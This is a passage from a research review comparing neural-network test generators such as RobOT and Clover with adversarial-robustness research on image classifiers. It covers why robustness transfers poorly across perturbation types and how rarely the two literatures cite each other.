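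The PGD scores for this network are odd. After ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, its accuracy was 86.5% on unaltered images and 85.0% under PGD, but only 68.9% under FGSM. PGD takes many steps, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as the single-step FGSM. Either the PGD run was badly configured or the fine-tuned network had misleading gradients. AutoAttack is more reliable here because it also includes a search that doesn't use gradients.

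To measure the effect of data leakage, Ghamizi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same seed images for retraining and evaluation. On the Carmon network with neuron coverage, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 95.2% on unaltered images and from 50.4% to 62.7% under AutoAttack. The largest increase was on Gowal28 with DeepGini, from 57.6% to 96.2% under AutoAttack. The best classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues built reached only 73.71% under the same attack, so Gowal28 had evidently memorized the labels of those seed images.

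These experiments test the scores as ways of choosing seeds. They don't test the images that DeepXplore would make by darkening a picture or DeepHunter would make by rotating one. However, the corruptions include changes unlike PGD's, and on those a test score rarely did better than a simpler way to use the same training time.

### RobOT

The strongest results in favour of retraining come from test generators that resemble attacks. In RobOT, Wang, Chen and colleagues replace coverage with a score based on the loss, because adversarial training works by lowering the loss on the permitted images where it is highest. They reasoned that the most useful test from each seed is one whose loss is close to the highest in its neighbourhood.

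For a seed $x_0$, a test $x^t$ and an epsilon-ball, their first-order loss is

$$c(x^t) = \epsilon \,\|\nabla_x L(x^t)\|_1 - \langle x^t - x_0,\; \nabla_x L(x^t) \rangle$$

The first term, $\epsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes, is the most the loss could rise between the seed and the edge of the ball if the slopes stayed constant. The second term is the part of that rise the test has already achieved. In the earlier linear example with 100 pixels, each slope has size 0.1, so the sum is 10. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the score is 0.5 at the seed, 0.25 when every pixel has moved halfway in the best direction, and 0 when every pixel has reached its limit. A score near zero therefore means that the attack can raise the loss only slightly more.

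The paper also gives a version for balls measured by Euclidean distance, $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L(x^t)\|_2$. This formula lacks the second term because the derivation centres the ball on the test instead of the seed. In the linear example it would give the same score everywhere in the ball, so it measures how steep the loss is rather than how close the search is to finishing.

RobOT generates tests, retrains the network on a selection of them, and repeats until the network meets a chosen standard of robustness. One selection rule takes equal numbers from all parts of the range of scores, and another takes half from the top and half from the bottom. The researchers tried RobOT on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and datasets of clothing pictures and house numbers. With 20 minutes of test generation, retraining on RobOT's images raised accuracy on attack images by an average of 51.1 points, compared with 34.2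 points for the coverage-guided tool ADAPT. RobOT also used fewer images, about 13,700 per dataset compared with ADAPT's 17,900. In a related experiment that retrained the networks on selected attack images, accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by less than 2 points.

The evaluation used 10,000 FGSM images and 10,000 PGD images for each dataset, so RobOT's gains were measured on the kind of change it was built to make. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were also mild. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.01 of the range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, and the ten PGD steps together could change a pixel by at most about 4 levels, half the usual limit.

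Wang, Chen and colleagues ran two tests on changes not used in training. In one, they retrained networks on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT and tested them on FGSM and PGD images. The average gains were 48.4%, 31.2% and 53.4%. Yan and colleagues' retrained networks stayed near zero under PGD, but their training images came from DeepHunter, which applies random transformations. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT all follow gradients, so their images are closer to an attacker's.

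In the other, they retrained networks on attack images and tested them on images from the same three tools. Average accuracy was 18.6 points lower on DeepXplore's images than on attack images, 26.4 points lower on DLFuzz's and 23.1 points lower on ADAPT's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the three tools' images was only 19.4%, 13.9% and 17.6%, respectively. The researchers concluded that attack images alone are not enough for retraining. They give no accuracy for the networks before retraining, so the results show that retraining protected much less against these tools than against attacks, but not whether it gave any protection against the tools. The result is still severe, because DLFuzz makes faint changes that look much like those of an attack.

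### Context-aware fuzzing

Clover, the fuzzer that Wang, Wei and colleagues built, looks for wrong answers that are surrounded by more of the same wrong answer. For a test $t$ that the network gives the wrong label $c$, it makes $k$ slightly altered copies $t_1, \dots, t_k$ and averages the network's confidence in $c$:

$$\mathrm{CC}(t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_c(t_i)$$

They call this mean the test's contextual confidence. For three copies with confidences of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, it is 0.57. A test with a higher score lies in a larger or denser region of error, and the researchers expected retraining to correct more of the network's behaviour there.

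Clover also reuses successful changes. If two seeds have the same correct label and the network has given the same wrong label to tests made from each, Clover adds the change that worked best on one seed to the best test so far from the other. It then follows the gradient for a few more steps, much as PGD does.

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared Clover with RobOT and ADAPT on four undefended networks, one each for clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each tool started from the same 18,000 training images, ran for half an hour to five hours, and supplied 1,000 to 6,000 images for retraining. Across all 64 combinations of these settings, accuracy on attack images rose by an average of 55.0 points with Clover, 32.2 with RobOT and 28.3 with ADAPT. Clover produced the largest gain in every combination.

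The study's most useful control was random selection. The researchers used each method to select failures for retraining from large pools of existing ones. Clover's rule beat random selection in all 84 comparisons. RobOT's rule, which takes equal numbers of failures from each part of the range of first-order loss, beat it in only 39, about what chance would give. DeepGini's rule never beat it. First-order loss was no use for choosing among failures, though it may still help a program generate them.

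Retraining on randomly chosen adversarial images raised accuracy on attack images by 34.9 points on average, and choosing them by Clover's rule raised it by 41.1, so most of that gain came from having any adversarial images in the training data. Clover's full method did better, at 55.0 points, because it also generated its own images. It allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, while the attacks in the CIFAR evaluation used a step of 0.01, so these networks had trained on larger changes than those in the test.

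The evaluation met the requirement for separate seeds, since the attack images, unlike the training images, came from the test set. But it contained only FGSM and PGD images, and the researchers reused the same images after retraining instead of attacking the retrained networks afresh. The RobOT paper is less clear on this point. Its definition of robustness requires an attack on the network being measured, but its experiment section describes a single set of attack images for each dataset.

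In one of Clover's best results, retraining a ResNet-20 on 6,000 images from a five-hour run raised its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 attack images by 81.2 points, so the retrained network must have classified at least 81.2% of them correctly. That score is higher than the one for the classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues built, but the ResNet-20 has only about 273,000 parameters and almost certainly isn't more robust. Its score comes from mild attacks that the researchers had aimed at an earlier version of the network.

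These gains are still useful for ranking generators, because all three tools used the same retraining procedure and test images. They are weak evidence of how well a retrained network would withstand a new attack, and no evidence of how well it would handle blur, fog or rotation.

### Other generators, and networks that already have a defence

Sensei, published by Gao and colleagues in 2020, uses a genetic search to choose altered images for training. Its baseline trains on the worst of $k$ random variants of each image, the search that Engstrom and colleagues had used with $k = 10$. Yang and colleagues describe Sensei as finding more failures and improving robustness more. Both methods choose from the same transformations, so comparing them can show which search supplies better training images, but not whether the benefit extends to other transformations.

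The gains Dai and colleagues report for TwinFuzz are limited in a similar way, because the attacks in their evaluation resemble those used to produce TwinFuzz's starting images.

Most retraining results come from undefended networks, where failures are easy to find. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried to include a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained only on attacked images. RobOT and ADAPT found no failures in it after 24 hours, even with twice the usual limit on how much an image could be changed. Clover found more than 5,000 in five hours. In published tests, the same network classified 82.9% of unaltered images correctly and 50.6% under PGD, so PGD caused errors on roughly another third of the test set.

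Wang, Wei and colleagues were not sure whether RobOT and ADAPT needed more time or had reached the limit of their methods, and left the network out of their analysis. The PGD figure makes a limit more likely, since the network evidently had failures to find. A tool that finds no failures in already defended networks cannot provide images for retraining them, however large its gains on undefended ones.

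## Why does robustness stay close to the changes a model was trained on?

Attack researchers independently found the same retraining problem as the testers did. A network trained to withstand either faint noise or slight rotation in pictures can still fail on the other, partly for simple logical reasons.

### The containment rule

Let $A_P(f)$ be the robust accuracy of network $f$ when the attacker may use any picture in perturbation set $P$. If every picture in set $S$ also belongs to set $T$, then

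$$A_S(f) \ge A_T(f)$$

because an attacker limited to $S$ has fewer options. Robustness on a whole perturbation set therefore carries over to all its subsets, but it guarantees nothing outside the set. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an adversary unforeseen if its perturbation set contains the one used in training and something more.

The rule applies only if a network is robust on the whole set. On small photographs, DeepHunter's limits allow almost every picture in the usual epsilon-ball, yet networks retrained on its images still had near-zero accuracy under PGD. This doesn't contradict the rule, because they were trained on random samples from DeepHunter's set, which rarely include the pixel patterns that PGD finds.

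The linear classifier with 100 pixels shows how narrow the benefit can be. It had 60 weights of +0.1 and 40 of −0.1, and the seed's total was 0.5. Suppose retraining on darkened pictures balances the weights, 50 positive and 50 negative, and keeps the total at 0.5. Darkening by $\delta$ now changes the total by

$$(50 \times 0.1 - 50 \times 0.1)\,\delta = 0$$

so darkening can no longer flip the label. An attacker who follows the gradient signs still flips it at $\epsilon = 0.05$, exactly as before. Darkening depends on the sum of the weights, but the attack depends on the sum of their sizes, which retraining did not change.

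Training against the attack can even make darkening more harmful. Suppose the training leaves 100 weights of +0.05, and the total is again 0.5. The attacker now has to change each pixel by 0.10, twice as much as before. But darkening by 0.10 now flips the label too, whereas the original classifier withstood any darkening below 0.25.

### Two kinds of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found the same narrowness when no attacker was involved. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions to sort pictures into 16 categories. Each network was more accurate than people on the distortion it was trained on, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

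Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. They look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance (6.25%) on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on everything they had trained on, but classified only 11% to 14% of pictures with the missing noise correctly. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right.

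Robustness can depend even on how a program fills the empty corners of a rotated picture. Engstrom and colleagues filled them either with black or with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Networks trained with one filling lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. Choosing between the two at random during training largely prevented this loss.

### Trade-offs between perturbation sets

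Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one network can withstand several kinds of attack. They studied an artificial task in which each input has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. Faint noise spread over the whole input can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the strong clue resists it. An attacker who may change one value by a large amount can reverse the strong clue but has little effect on the weak ones taken together. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two attacks. They proved a similar, slightly weaker result for faint noise and rotations, since a rotation can hide the strong clue among the weak ones.

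They caution that real data is far more complicated, but their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar conflict. A network trained in an epsilon-ball of 4 levels out of 255 kept 71.0% accuracy there. When the attacker could choose a rotation and shift instead, its accuracy fell to 8.7%. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy in the epsilon-ball.

Training on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each picture gave 65.7% accuracy against an attacker who could also choose between them. This was a large improvement, although a network that matched both specialists could have reached 71.0%. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with fainter noise, accuracy fell to 56.0%. The containment rule doesn't cover these combined pictures because they belong to neither of the original sets.

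Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and adversarial training taught one network's first layer to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Raising a black pixel by up to $\epsilon$ therefore had no effect, but larger changes to a few pixels got through. The network kept 91.4% accuracy in the epsilon-ball but only 11.3% under a limit on Euclidean distance, which allows larger changes to single pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that epsilon-ball training on MNIST cut accuracy under their grid of rotations and shifts from 26.0% to 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised that accuracy slightly, from 2.8% to 6.0%.

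Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tried a wider range of attacks on 48 adversarially trained networks. They used 100 ImageNet classes and scored each network $f$ against each attack $A$ at six strengths:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under an attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy found by training a network against that same attack. A score of 100 means that the network matches that best accuracy. The "unforeseen" score is an average over six attacks: pixel changes whose total size is limited, an elastic warp, JPEG compression, fog, snow and a wavy pattern called Gabor noise.

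| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Epsilon-ball score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Epsilon-ball, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Epsilon-ball, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Epsilon-ball, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean distance, best limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the training limit from 4 to 32 levels increased the epsilon-ball score by 16 points but lowered the unforeseen score by more than 10. Lower accuracy in general explains part of that drop. But the unforeseen score fell by a quarter, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only about a sixth, so the stronger training probably did harm beyond the general loss of accuracy.

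Kang, Sun and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their results are more encouraging, since even the worst adversarially trained network in their table scored almost twice as high as the ordinary one. Training with a limit on Euclidean distance improved results substantially against every attack except fog. Training with both kinds of limit at once took twice the computation but raised the best score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

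### Why fog is different

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation for the trouble with fog. A computer can split any picture into patterns that vary slowly across it (low frequencies) and fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). Noise adds a lot of fine detail and blur removes it, whereas fog and lower contrast mostly affect the slow patterns. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies. That should help with noise and blur and do harm in fog. Their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five severities, mostly fit:

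| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions on which accuracy fell by more than the 9 points lost on unaltered pictures. The losses on brightness and contrast could just reflect a general drop in accuracy.

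A more direct test by Yin and colleagues supports the explanation. When they added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

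This may explain why PGD-trained networks lost accuracy on DeepHunter's images, since DeepHunter changes brightness and contrast. But DeepHunter also adds noise and blur, and PGD training should help with those. Testing the two groups separately could check this explanation. Yang and colleagues grouped noise with brightness and contrast, so gains on noise could have offset losses on the other two.

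### Can a gradient attack rotate or blur a picture?

Yang and colleagues chose their groups to test another explanation, which they attribute to Yan and colleagues. According to this explanation, gradient methods cannot make changes such as rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and blur because these are "non-differentiable". PGD as testers normally run it does not make these changes, but it is wrong to call them non-differentiable.

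Blur is one of the easiest operations to differentiate. A simple horizontal blur replaces pixel $x_i$ with

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{3}(x_{i-1} + x_i + x_{i+1})$$

so raising any of the three original pixels by 1 raises the result by one third. The program can multiply these slopes by those of the network's loss and continue back to the original picture.

Rotation takes one more step. A pixel in the rotated picture usually corresponds to a point between pixels in the original, so the program interpolates. If the point is a fraction $t$ of the way from a pixel with value $a$ to one with value $b$, the new value is $(1-t)a + tb$, and its slope in $t$ is $b - a$. With $a = 40$ and $b = 200$, moving the point by 0.01 changes the value by 1.6. A full rotation interpolates among four pixels, but the principle is the same. Since the angle $\theta$ determines every such point, the slope of the loss with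 respect to the angle is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i} \cdot \frac{dx'_i}{d\theta}$$

The slope can jump at angles where a point crosses from one group of pixels to the next, but this is not a problem in practice. If a program copies the nearest pixel without interpolating, its output changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A researcher can avoid this by using interpolation.

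Researchers have run gradient searches through all these kinds of change. Engstrom and colleagues followed the gradient with respect to the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, ran PGD through crops, rotations and zooms to find pixel changes that would still work after those transformations. Kang, Sun and colleagues made differentiable versions of fog, snow and JPEG compression, which normally includes rounding.

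Rotation is hard to train against because the loss has many separate peaks, but trainers can get around this with a random search. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture, which raised accuracy under the full grid of rotations and shifts from 2.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 52.8% on ImageNet. PGD training failed to protect against rotation because its perturbation set did not include rotation. Yang and colleagues' own experiment also counts against the differentiability explanation, since PGD training repaired failures from the "differentiable" changes no better than failures from the other changes.

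### Where robustness does carry over

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how close a corruption has to be to the training changes for the benefit to carry over. They ran pictures through a network before and after each transformation and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. This gives every transformation $t$ a position $g(t)$. The distance from a set $A$ of training transformations to a corruption is then

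$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\| g(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[g(c)] \big\|$$

where $c$ stands for random versions of the corruption. They used the nearest training transformation because a few similar examples are often enough. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues calculated this distance for all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, its rank correlation with the error rate was above 0.6. Leaving a corruption out of training therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the training may include a similar change. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur.

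They then built ten new ImageNet corruptions that were about as hard as the standard ones but as different from them as possible. The table shows how much each training method lowered the error rate compared with ordinary training, in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and the other methods mix many kinds of change.

| Training method | Standard corruptions | New corruptions |
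|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian lost almost all its benefit, but the broader methods kept more than half of theirs.

Other experiments that trained on varied changes also found that robustness transferred to new ones. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 after removing brightness and contrast from its list of changes. AutoAugment still raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 77% to 86% and improved results on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog. They also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 tests, and on impulse noise it rose from 54% to 90%.

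This result is compatible with the 11% to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues found, although the two look very different. When Yin and colleagues left out impulse noise, the training data still contained shot noise and speckle noise. Geirhos and colleagues left out one of only two types of noise, and training on the other didn't help.

Much larger training sets may also help. In the tests by Kang, Sun and colleagues, training on about a billion images raised one network's unforeseen score from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Both scores are far below the 50.7 from adversarial training with a Euclidean limit.

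Yin and colleagues found that data augmentation rarely helps with every type of corruption. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites them for its claim that augmentation is a dominant approach that consistently improves corruption robustness, but "consistently" is too strong.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers still measure robustness mostly one perturbation set at a time. RobustBench keeps separate rankings for different perturbation limits. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the ranking for an epsilon-ball of 8 levels, compared with 20 in the ranking for a limit on Euclidean distance. The newest of the 98 date from 2024.

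Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier from that year, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, was still first in the epsilon-ball ranking according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Progress on this benchmark has therefore been slow, though some of the remaining errors are on attacked pictures that people can't classify reliably either.

A network can rank high in the epsilon-ball ranking and still resist other kinds of change less well. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from that ranking under several distance limits and reported an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points.

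## Do the two literatures cite each other?

No published study appears to have counted citations between test generation and adversarial robustness research. The available evidence comes from paper counts that researchers made for other purposes and from the papers' own reference lists.

### Where the papers appear

For their study of hazards, Ghamizi and colleagues collected 86 papers on testing learned models from 2018 to 2022 and sorted them by venue. They counted papers at ICSE or FSE, for example, as software engineering and those at NeurIPS or ICML as machine learning. Software engineering had 68 of the papers (79%) and machine learning had 13 (15%).

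These shares depend on the search terms, which combined "machine learning" or "deep learning" with words such as "testing" and "fuzzing". Ghamizi and colleagues then added the papers that the matching papers used for comparison. A paper that calls its inputs adversarial examples would seldom match, so the figures mostly describe where researchers publish work they call testing. A wider search gives a very different total. *Secure Deep Learning Engineering*, a 2018 review of deep learning from a software quality perspective, already covered 223 works.

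Attack research is by far the larger of the two literatures. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, lists 8,984 English-language articles on *adversarial machine learning* from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China, which it gives as 27% of the world total. That implies about 33,000 articles worldwide, although the topic probably includes poisoned training data and other attacks that do not alter a model's inputs.

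### Ten reference lists

The table covers ten papers that earlier sections discuss. The last column counts each testing paper's references to work on attacks, defences and measures of robustness, and each robustness paper's references to test generators, coverage criteria and studies of either. Work on formal verification, privacy and poisoned training data counts for neither field.

| Paper | Field | References counted | To the other field |
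|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (2017) | Testing | 90 | 18 |
| DeepHunter (2018) | Testing | 95 | 19 |
| Yan and colleagues (2020) | Testing | 80 | 18 |
| RobOT, Wang and colleagues (2021) | Testing | 54 | 21 |
| Riccio and Tonella (2022) | Testing | 61 | 0 |
| FuzzInsight, Vekariya and colleagues (2026) | Testing | 51 | 1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues (2017, later version) | Robustness | 30 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2019) | Robustness | 73 | 0 |
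| Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) | Robustness | 61 | 0 |
| RobustBench (2020, later version) | Robustness | 104 | 0 |

Of the 431 references in the testing papers, 77 (18%) are to robustness research. None of the 268 references in the robustness papers are to testing research. Some references are hard to classify, so another reader's count for a testing paper might differ by two or three.

Publication dates do not explain the zeros, because all four robustness papers cite work from 2018 or later, by which time DeepXplore and DeepTest were both available. For *RobustBench* (2020), the count covers the alphabetical reference list only as far as Papernot. Citations of TensorFuzz (under Odena), DLFuzz (Guo) and DeepGauge (Ma) would appear in that part of the list, but citations of DeepXplore (Pei) and DeepTest (Tian) would come after it.

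These ten hand-picked papers are a convenience sample. Yan et al. and the RobOT team both set out to compare testing with attacks, so the testing papers in the sample probably cite more robustness research than testing papers usually do.

### What the testers cite attacks for

Pei and colleagues cite attack research mainly to explain how DeepXplore differs from it. They also compare DeepXplore with the method from the FGSM paper in two experiments, one on neuron coverage and one on retraining.

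The DeepHunter paper first cites 17 of its 19 robustness references (18 distinct works, one listed twice) in a single paragraph near the end. The paragraph lists attacks and defences, then states that none of the defences is robust enough against an attacker who adapts to it, citing a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner on bypassing ten detection methods. But the listed defences include the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its stated limit, and a certified defence, which comes with a proof for a given perturbation set.

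DeepHunter wrongly says that TensorFuzz relies on basic neuron coverage, when TensorFuzz measures distances between sets of activations. So DeepHunter's citations show that its authors knew of the other field's papers, but overstate how much they took from them.

Yan and colleagues depend more heavily on attack research. They use PGD to generate one of the two sets of images they compare, and again for adversarial training. RobOT depends on such research even more, since it takes its central formula from a robustness paper.

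Riccio and Tonella cite no attack papers, unless one counts an earlier paper on robustness to feature perturbations by Dunn and colleagues, whose tool they were evaluating. They discuss "adversarial" test generators but cite only other testing papers for them. The work of Tramèr and colleagues on label changes inside the epsilon-ball would have been relevant to their study.

FuzzInsight cites only one robustness work, the common corruptions benchmark, to support its choice of image changes. Vekariya and colleagues say that retraining on adversarial data is standard practice in machine learning, but cite no source. The lack of attack papers is partly deliberate, as they associate strict limits on pixel changes with adversarial input generation and left them out for that reason.

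The researchers used the benchmark's changes to fuzz images and retrained networks on the results, despite the benchmark's advice against training on those changes. They report an average gain of 77.5 percentage points on held-out fuzzed images, which is little evidence of improvement on other kinds of change.

In the table, robustness research accounts for between 20% and 39% of the references in the first four testing papers and close to zero in the last two. This may be partly because testers had their own literature to cite by 2022. Two papers on rather different subjects are too few to establish a decline, and Ghamizi and colleagues drew openly on robustness research in 2023.

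### The zeros on the robustness side

Some of the missing citations would have been to closely related work. Engstrom and colleagues attacked classifiers with rotations and shifts a few months after DeepTest had applied small rotations to road images. DeepTest had also used fog, blur and brightness changes, all of which are in the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019.

Hendrycks and Dietterich did cite work outside their own field. Nine of their 61 references are to speech recognition, where researchers had long tested systems on noisy recordings. They also took a method from the speech papers, histogram equalization, which evens out the contrast of a picture before it goes into the network. Equalizing the pictures and training ResNet-50 further on them lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 74.5%.

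The related work discussion in *VanillaBench* (July 2026), the newest robustness paper here, still mentions no test generators. It covers robustness benchmarks and the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy.

The difference in size between the fields could explain much of this. Suppose robustness researchers drew their references at random from one pool that held the 33,000 articles implied by ETO's figures and the 86 testing papers. The expected number of testing papers among 268 references would be

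$$268 \times \frac{86}{33{,}000 + 86} \approx 0.7$$

and the chance of drawing none would be about 50%. Four reference lists without a single testing paper would then be unremarkable.

This calculation is crude because the two totals cover different years and researchers don't choose references at random. The result also depends heavily on the count of 86 testing papers, which came from a narrow search. If the pool held ten times as many testing papers, the expected number would be about seven, and the chance of drawing none would be roughly one in a thousand. The zeros show that these four papers made no use of testing papers, but they are weak evidence that robustness researchers avoid them.

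### People who work in both fields

Some robustness researchers must have known about test generation, because they had done it themselves. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow wrote with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2019. Goodfellow and Andersen also co-wrote the paper by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues on which attackers would need their changes to be invisible.

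Goodfellow is also an author of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and its acknowledgements thank Olsson for comments on a draft. The paper does not cite TensorFuzz, which had been public for about seven months by then. It could have mentioned fuzzers where it recommends random search as a check on gradient attacks. Goodfellow knew about TensorFuzz, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. The authors probably did not think a tool for finding numerical errors had much bearing on how to evaluate a defence.

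Several of the people who built the first test generators also worked on defences, and robustness researchers cite that work. Suman Jana, who co-wrote DeepXplore and DeepTest, also co-wrote a 2019 paper on a defence with provable guarantees. *RobustBench* cites that paper, as do Carlini and colleagues, who cite neither DeepXplore nor DeepTest. *RobustBench* also cites *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), whose five authors include Junfeng Yang of DeepXplore, Baishakhi Ray of DeepTest, and Ziyuan Zhong, who later measured neighbour accuracy with Ray.

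One robustness paper connects three of the testing studies. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* appeared at ICML in 2019, and its authors include Yisen Wang, Xingjun Ma and Quanquan Gu. Each of the three studies is linked to it in a different way:

- Yan and colleagues cite it when they explain why adversarial training was hard to get working on their networks.
- Gu is also an author of the study by Harel-Canada and colleagues that put a coverage term inside PGD and the C&W attack. The study appeared at FSE, a software engineering conference, and another of its authors is Miryung Kim, a software engineering researcher.
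- Ma is also an author of RobOT, which takes its first-order loss from the ICML paper.

The debt in the third case is explicit. Wang and colleagues start from a general form of the score for a test $x^t$:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \;\langle x - x^t,\; \nabla_x L(x^t) \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted images around the seed. They credit the ICML paper with proving that, for an epsilon-ball, this maximum has the simple formula that RobOT uses. They derived the less sound version, for Euclidean distance, themselves.

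Ma's part in RobOT also affects its count of robustness citations, since Ma co-wrote seven of the 21 robustness papers it cites. Without those seven, robustness research would still make up 14 of the remaining 47 references (30%), a larger share than in any other testing paper in the table. The RobOT abstract treats the two vocabularies as interchangeable, describing adversarial examples as "a.k.a. bugs".

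Ghamizi and colleagues name three papers that inspired their list of hazards: a survey of machine learning testing, a study of pitfalls by security researchers, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The older definition of testing covers any activity that reveals bugs, and they propose adding that the bugs should be useful for improving the model. Their "striking illustration" is adversarial examples, because adversarial training uses them to improve the model.

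Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 testing papers from leading software engineering venues. Most would fit this definition poorly, because 21 did not use their tests to improve the model. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that software engineers, who have worked with learned models for a much shorter time than machine learning researchers, may not know all of machine learning's best practices.

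## What did each community miss?

Testers mostly missed the evaluation standards that attack researchers had developed after repeatedly seeing defences fail. Attack researchers paid little attention to three practical problems that testers worked on: which inputs to label, how often a network will fail in use, and whether a repair has caused new failures.

### The audit of testing papers

Ghamizi and colleagues graded the 30 testing papers in their study against the ten hazards. Every paper handled at least three hazards inadequately. Of the 21 that did not use their tests to improve a network, 19 generated new test inputs.

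The table lists six of the audit's findings next to the closest advice in the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. The second number in each pair excludes papers to which the auditors thought the hazard did not apply.

| Shortcoming | Papers | Closest item in the 2019 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Tested only undefended networks | 22 of 24 | Compare with earlier defences that nobody has broken |
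| Used unsuitable measures, such as bug counts | 16 of 30 | Count success per seed and plot it against the permitted change |
| Used no state-of-the-art robustness evaluation | 30 of 30 | Use the strongest attacks, including one without gradients |
| Retrained and evaluated on the same seeds | 7 of 9 | None |
| Had no control for extra training | 7 of 9 | Remove parts of the defence one at a time (a partial match) |
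| Did not compare with adversarial training | 8 of 8 | Compare with earlier defences |

The auditors marked a hazard as not applicable if its remedy did not exist when a paper appeared. They excused six papers for testing only undefended networks because, according to the audit, no robust networks were publicly available at the time. This seems generous, since Mądry and colleagues had described adversarial training in 2017 and Gilmer and colleagues experimented on that group's MNIST network in 2018. But a robust digit classifier would not have helped a tester who worked with large photographs.

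The audit is too harsh in another respect. It excuses 21 papers from comparing their method with adversarial training because they did not aim at robustness. That leaves at most nine that did, yet the audit describes 22 papers as evaluating "robustness improvements" only on undefended networks. The figure of 22 makes sense as a count of papers that used no defended network, but many of them made no claim about robustness.

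### What testers could have used, and when

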